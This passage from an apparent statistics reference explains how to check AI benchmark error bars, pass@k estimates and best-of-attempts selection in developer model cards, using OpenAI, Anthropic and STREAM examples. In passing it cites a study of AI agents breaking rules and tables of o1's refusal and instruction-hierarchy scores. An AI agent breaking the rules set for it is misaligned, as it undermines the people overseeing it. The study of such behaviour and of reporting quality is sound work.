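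The standard way to estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts is to average over every possible choice of k attempts. If a model makes N attempts at an item and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no success. For one success in 16 attempts, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts, and 455 of them leave out the successful one. The estimate is therefore 1 − 455/1,820, or 0.75. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true pass@12.

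If OpenAI instead chose the 12 best attempts for each challenge, the successful one would always be among them, and the challenge would count as fully solved.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Unbiased pass@12 | Best 12 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 1 |

Choosing the best 12 of 16 attempts turns a score labeled pass@12 into pass@16. The difference matters only for challenges that the model rarely solves. OpenAI reports that o3 completed 59% of the professional-level challenges. If that figure came from the best 12 attempts, and o3 had solved each completed challenge exactly once in 16 attempts, the unbiased pass@12 score would be 44%.

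That is an extreme case, and the maximum average effect is smaller. If a model fails a challenge with probability q on each attempt, choosing the best 12 of 16 attempts raises its expected score by q¹² − q¹⁶. This gain peaks at 10.5 points, when the model solves the challenge in about 7% of attempts, and is practically zero when the model solves it half the time.

OpenAI's wording fits either reading, and also a third in which OpenAI ran several batches of 16 attempts with different prompts or software and reported the best batch. The card mentions testing a variety of methods for getting the most out of the models. Under the third reading, the formula could be correct for the chosen batch, and the selection would be like Anthropic's choice of snapshot.

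Recomputing an error bar wouldn't distinguish these readings. Most challenges have a pass@12 score close to 0 or 1 however OpenAI chose the attempts, so the error bar for new challenges would be close to the binomial error bar calculated from the number of challenges. The number of successes on each challenge would show which reading is correct.

Reporting the best of several attempts isn't misleading in itself. An attacker who tries to break into a system 12 times needs only one success and will know when it happens. OpenAI gives a similar reason in the o1 card for reporting pass@128 on coding interview questions. These questions include the tests that a correct program must pass, so a model could check its answers and submit one that works. On SWE-bench, where the model can't see the tests, OpenAI reports pass@1.

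By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal hacking challenges because they had become too easy for its models. One of the replacements, ExploitBench, also combines attempts, but OpenAI publishes the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. For each of 41 software flaws, it counts how many of 16 steps towards an attack the model reached in any of five attempts. The model gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt ran code of the model's choosing. Readers can therefore tell that Astra's score of 100% is a best-of-five result.

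### Measuring the same model again

The best way to detect selection from outside is to compare two measurements of the same model on the same items. The second can come from a later report or from an outsider's own run. A score picked for being high will tend to be lower the next time, because it was high partly by chance.

As with any rerun on fixed items, the comparison needs only the noise from the attempts. With K₁ attempts per item in one measurement and K₂ in the other, the standard error of the difference is

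√((A/n) × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂))

An outsider won't know A, but it can't be more than p(1 − p), so using p(1 − p) in its place gives an upper limit on the standard error. If the gap is more than 1.96 times that limit, luck in the attempts is unlikely to explain it, however the items vary in difficulty.

A single comparison is unlikely to detect selection. If a developer published the best of five equal versions, each run once, and an outsider reran the winner once, the drop would be statistically significant only about 9% of the time, even if the outsider knew A exactly. Adding questions to the test doesn't help, because the gain from selection and the noise shrink at the same rate. Rerunning the model ten times raises the chance of detection to only about 11%, because the published score is still a single noisy run. Combining results from ten separate tests raises it to about 77%. A checker should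 therefore look for scores that fall on most tests rather than for one large drop.

The two measurements must also use the same version of the model, the same grader and the same harness, which is the software that runs the test. In recent reports, one of these often differs. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 gives 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but the GPT-5 card says its tests used a setting that makes the model write more. For Astra, OpenAI changed the scoring of ExploitBench and improved the grader of another hacking test, and it warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

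Some repeated figures aren't new measurements. The o1 and o3 cards both give o1's scores on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, in the same 14 languages besides English, and all 14 scores match to three decimals. If a third of the variance came from the attempts, independent single runs of about 14,000 questions would match that closely in any given language less than one time in five. OpenAI almost certainly copied the figures, so the match isn't evidence that the scores are repeatable.

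Other o1 results changed between the same two cards, from December 2024 and April 2025, so OpenAI must have measured or graded them again. These repeated results are the closest to a usable pair among the reports examined here. However, OpenAI states that the comparison figures for o1 come from the latest version of the model, so the version may have changed too, and comparing the results can't isolate the effect of selection.

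| Test (higher is better) | o1 in December 2024 | o1 in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, general facts | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| PersonQA, facts about people | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Obeying the system over the developer | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Obeying the system over the user | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Obeying the developer over the user | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Keeping a phrase secret for a developer | 0.70 | 0.89 |

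SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions. With one attempt at each, random variation between attempts gives the difference between the two scores a 95% margin of error of at most 2.2 points. The scores are equal when rounded to the nearest point, so there is no sign of selection on this benchmark.

The PersonQA score fell by eight points, or at least seven after allowing for rounding. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions in either card. With one attempt at each of more than about 390 questions, a seven-point drop would be too large to attribute to chance variation between attempts, even if o1 had about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. With 100 questions, chance could easily explain the drop.

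OpenAI also reports how often o1 gave a false answer on PersonQA, which fell from 20% in December to 16% in April. Right and wrong answers together covered 75% of the questions in December and 63% in April, so the later o1 seems to have declined more questions. When o1 did answer, it was right about as often, 73% of the time in December and 75% in April. This looks more like a change in the model, its instructions or the grading than a lucky run in December.

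The rest of the table doesn't look like selection either. Scores selected for being high should mostly fall on a second measurement. OpenAI printed nine of o1's results on following the right instructions in both cards, including five not in the table. Seven rose, one of them by 19 points, and two fell by one point each. To separate selection from a change of version, someone would have to run the December version of o1 again with the original graders.

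## Working back from a mismatch to its cause

Suppose a report gives a score of 50% ± 3.5 points on 100 unrelated pass-or-fail items, with four attempts at each, and doesn't explain the ± figure. A 95% interval for performance on new items would have a half-width between 4.9 and 9.8 points, so this bar is too narrow to be one. Several other procedures could have produced it, and some of them are perfectly proper. A checker who tries the possibilities in a fixed order can shorten the list, but often can't get it down to one. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

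### The check in order

1. Find the score, the number of items n and the number of attempts per item K for this particular run of the test. Confirm that the score is a possible fraction of n × K attempts. Note whether the items come in groups and whether answers can earn partial credit.
2. Find both ends of the bar, and work out how far rounding or an error in reading the chart could have moved them.
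3. Calculate the bar that these inputs would give at one standard error and at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence. For a small test or a score near 0% or 100%, try the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals as well as the simple formula.
4. If the model made several attempts per item, calculate the permitted range at each confidence level instead of a single width. With partial credit, only the upper limit applies. If the items come in C groups of similar size, use C in place of n for the upper limit.
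5. List every procedure that could still have produced the bar, including those that treat the items as fixed, and look at the report's other bars to see which procedures fit them too.

In the example, a printed 3.5 could have been rounded from anything between 3.45 and 3.55. The permitted range is 2.5 to 5.0 points for one standard error, 4.1 to 8.2 for a 90% interval, 4.9 to 9.8 for a 95% interval and 6.4 to 12.9 for a 99% interval. The bar can therefore only be one standard error if the developer treated the items as a sample, but it could be a 90%, 95% or 99% interval if the developer resampled attempts on fixed items.

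The stated inputs could also be wrong. At 50% accuracy, an error bar of 3.5 points could be one standard error on 200 items with a single attempt each, or the half-width of a 95% interval on about 784 such items.

### From the pattern to the possible causes

The table lists common patterns. "Expected width" means the 95% half-width from the simple formula for n unrelated items.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What to look at next |
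|---|---|---|
| About half the expected width | One standard error; attempt resampling; four attempts at equally hard items; about four times as many items as the checker assumed | Tests with one attempt per item |
| Below the lower limit | One standard error; a 90% interval; attempt resampling; more items or attempts than stated; chance error in the estimate, if the gap is small | Bars with different values of K |
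| Above the upper limit | A correct allowance for related items or for a judge model's errors; a 99% interval; fewer items than stated; a copying mistake | Whether the items come in groups |
| Exact match | The simple formula, used correctly; the same formula on related items or partial credit; either of these around a score picked for being high | How the test was built and how the developer chose the score |
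| Zero width | The simple formula or ordinary bootstrap at 0% or 100%; attempt resampling when every item gave the same result each time; a bar too short to see; no bar at all | The score and K |

Every row includes at least one cause that involves no mistake. Even a zero-width bar can correctly describe a model that gives the same result on every rerun. But it describes the model's true pass rate poorly, which is why *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses Wilson intervals. Each of its experimental conditions has only 25 trials, and many score exactly 0% or 100%. For 0 out of 25, the Wilson interval reaches 13%.

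### Two procedures with the same width

In the opening example, two very different procedures give nearly identical error bars. Suppose, as in Miller's worked example, that the items' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Step | One standard error, resampling items | 95% interval, resampling attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.0833 | 0 (items fixed) |
| Variance from four attempts | 0.0417 | 0.0417 × 3/4 = 0.0313 |
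| Total, divided by 100 items | 0.00125 | 0.000313 |
| Square root, in points | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.96 |
| Half-width | 3.54 points | 3.46 points |

The factor of 3/4 is the share of this variance that resampling four attempts captures. Without this factor, the second half-width would be 4.0 points and a checker could tell the two bars apart.

Both bars round to 3.5. Knowing how much the items vary in difficulty wouldn't help, because a half-width of 3.5 implies about the same variance between items (0.08) under either procedure. Four attempts isn't a special case, either:

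| Attempts per item | One standard error, resampling items | 95% interval, resampling attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

If the same report includes a test with one attempt per item, a visible error bar on that test rules out attempt resampling for it, and probably for the other tests. A test with ten or more attempts per item would also distinguish the two procedures, if the checker knows roughly how much the items vary.

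The ambiguity doesn't matter to a reader who wants a 95% interval for performance on new items, because roughly doubling the bar gives 6.9 points in either case. But someone planning to rerun the same 100 items needs to know which procedure the developer used, because only the attempt-resampling bar describes variation between reruns.

### False alarms

The simplest reason for flagging a correct error bar is misreading the chart, and short bars are the easiest to misread. If one pixel represents 0.2 points, misreading the two ends by one pixel each in opposite directions changes a one-point half-width by 20%.

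A wrong item count can have a larger effect. A checker who didn't notice that Anthropic used only part of CharXiv would calculate a half-width a third smaller than the correct one and wrongly flag the reported error bar.

Tests with the same name can have different questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that the reports for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, with slightly different questions from the final version. OpenAI also asked for one correct answer per question, whereas the test's designers recommend asking for all of them. The older o1 and o3 both scored 59% in OpenAI's format, but 35% and 44% respectively in the recommended one. A checker who took the score from one source and the item count from another could be combining two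 different tests.

Correctly clustering the standard error causes a third kind of false alarm, which Miller's suggested reporting format would prevent. One of his fictional results is a DROP score of 87.1 with a standard error of 0.8, from 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The simple formula gives 0.34, so a checker who knew only the number of questions would think the error bar was more than twice as wide as it should be. A checker who also knew the number of passages could work out that the standard error would be as high as about 1.4 if the model scored the same on every question about a passage, so the printed 0.8 is well within the possible range.

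### Bars that pass but shouldn't

An error bar calculated without accounting for clustering passes the simple check, as does a correctly calculated bar around the best of several runs. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems with generated test conversations, acknowledges the first problem in its own intervals, which are calculated as if the conversations were independent and may be too narrow when many come from the same template.

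An error bar can follow the formula and still need careful reading. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports that the model GPT-OSS complied in 88.6% of 4,290 trials, with a 95% interval from 87.7% to 89.6%, which matches the formula. But each condition had 25 trials, so there were at least 172 conditions. If every condition scored exactly 0% or 100%, rerunning the same conditions would always give the same rate. The correct half-width for a rerun would then be zero, so the printed half-width of about one point would be too wide. It would be too narrow for new conditions of the same kind, where the correct half-width would be up to 4.8 points.

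Two departures from the simple formula can also cancel out. In Miller's real data for MGSM, the clustered standard error is 1.62 points and the simple one is 0.86. A developer who allowed for clustering but plotted one standard error would draw a half-width of 1.62, close to the 1.69 of a 95% interval that ignored clustering. The first bar has a width ratio of 0.96, which looks like a match on any chart, although a 95% interval that allowed for clustering would have a half-width of 3.2.

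### Checking many bars at once

Recomputing a printed error bar for single-attempt items involves no randomness, only rounding error. Random variation arises when the developer used a bootstrap or the checker has to measure the bar from a chart. The half-width of a 95% bootstrap interval typically varies between runs by about 3% with 1,000 redraws and about 7% with 200.

A checker who measures 60 correct error bars, with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, should expect about three false flags and has a 95% chance of at least one. Publishing only the most suspicious bar is selective reporting, as it is when a developer publishes only the best run.

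One remedy is to widen the tolerance. If measurement errors are typically 5% of the bar's width, a 10% tolerance falsely flags about 5% of correct bars, the same rate as above. To keep the chance of any false flag among 60 bars to 5%, the tolerance must be about 17%. A tolerance that wide would still catch a bar showing one standard error, but would miss one that was 10% too narrow.

Counting the flags is more useful. If the errors are independent, seven or more false flags among 60 bars would happen only about 3% of the time. The average ratio is also more precise than any single ratio. With 5% measuring errors on each of 25 bars, the average has a typical error of 1%, which is just enough to tell a ratio of 0.51 (one standard error) from 0.50 (four attempts at equally hard items). Averaging won't remove errors that have a common source, such as a misread axis.

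The pattern across a report can also help identify the cause. If the developer plotted one standard error throughout, all the single-attempt tests will have ratios near 0.51. Adjusting for clustering should widen the bars only on tests with related items, and a wrong item count should affect only one test. On the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, for example, three bars were clearly too wide. Nearly all the others matched the 95% formula, so it was reasonable to suspect that those three had different item counts.

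### What a report would need to disclose

Seven pieces of information would settle nearly all of these ambiguities. The table compares them with Miller's suggested tables and with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

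| Disclosure | What it would settle | Miller's tables | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Whether the developer used the whole test | Yes | Yes, and how it chose any subset |
| Attempts per item | How far repetition could narrow the bar | No | Yes, for full credit |
| Number of clusters | Whether a wide bar allows for related items | Yes | No |
| Confidence level | One standard error or an interval | Yes, always a standard error | Yes |
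| What the procedure redraws | Whether the bar covers new items or only reruns | Implied by his formulas | No |
| Excluded attempts | Whether the score or n has changed | No | In part, for refusals and ambiguous questions |
| Result for every item | Nearly everything above | No | No |

STREAM counts only information printed in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for an item count that readers have to find elsewhere. To meet the minimum standard for uncertainty, the report must give a suitable measure, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs.

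A report could meet both requirements and still leave unclear whether its interval allows for the choice of questions, which is the most important ambiguity. STREAM's model example has this problem. In it, an invented system scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. A neighbouring example gives the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2%, apparently across runs. If so, ten runs would give a half-width of 5.1 points, close to the printed interval's 5.2, so the interval seems to describe reruns of the same questions. A developer who copied the format exactly could publish an error bar too narrow for any claim beyond those questions.

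A developer could remove this ambiguity without publishing individual results. For unrelated pass-or-fail items, it would only need to report how many items the model passed on none of its attempts, how many on one, and so on. These counts, five in the opening example, would let a reader recompute both the item-resampling bar and the attempt-resampling bar. For related items, the reader would also need the results by cluster.

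Newer guidance recommends some of the same things. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals, but such guidance often doesn't specify a method. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, doesn't cover how to interpret results.

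McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They wrote in August 2025 that no standard for documenting such tests was widely used.

### How many reports comply

A limited search found no count of how many recent developer reports give everything needed to check an error bar. The closest evidence comes from Reed and colleagues, who compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote those reports. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled confidence intervals. OpenAI described its bootstrap elsewhere in the o3 card but didn't label the individual results.

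Across all kinds of STREAM criteria, Google's report met 5 of the 19 that applied, at least in part, for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

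In *Evaluation Cards*, a much larger audit, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped these by model, test and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. These settings aren't used to calculate an error bar, but a developer that omits them may well omit the number of attempts too.

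In the same audit, Reuel and colleagues flag any two scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5%, and acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variation, which depends on sample size. In the opening example, with 100 items of evenly spread difficulty, two single runs of the same model would differ by more than five points over a third of the time.

Academic papers often omit measures of uncertainty too. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers introducing or using benchmarks reported any statistics. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed fairness tests for hiring software and found that 21 of 28 sets of results had no measure of variability.

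### Why developers withhold item-level results

Developers seldom explain directly why they withhold item-by-item results, and Anthropic and OpenAI give no reason in the statements described here. McCaslin and colleagues quote a general commitment by Anthropic to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a yearly assessment of AI companies, OpenAI answered a question about reproducibility by pointing to its free testing software and published prompts. The assessors gave OpenAI points for publishing its test results but none for reproducibility, because the software doesn't cover all the tests in the o3 card.

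Reed and colleagues suggest possible reasons for other omissions. Example questions about biological weapons might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Details of how a developer got the best performance out of its model may be commercially valuable.

These are good reasons to keep questions and answers private, but they apply much less to a list of passes and failures with anonymous item numbers. With such a list, outsiders could check the error bar and also fit statistical models like NIST's, which use item-level results to estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variance comes from each source. NIST tried this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) already provides a common format for evaluation results that has room for individual outputs.

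If a developer thinks even an anonymous list is too sensitive to publish, it could use STREAM's procedure for sensitive details. Under that procedure, the developer gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about it in the report. An institute with the full results could recompute the error bars and confirm what they measure.
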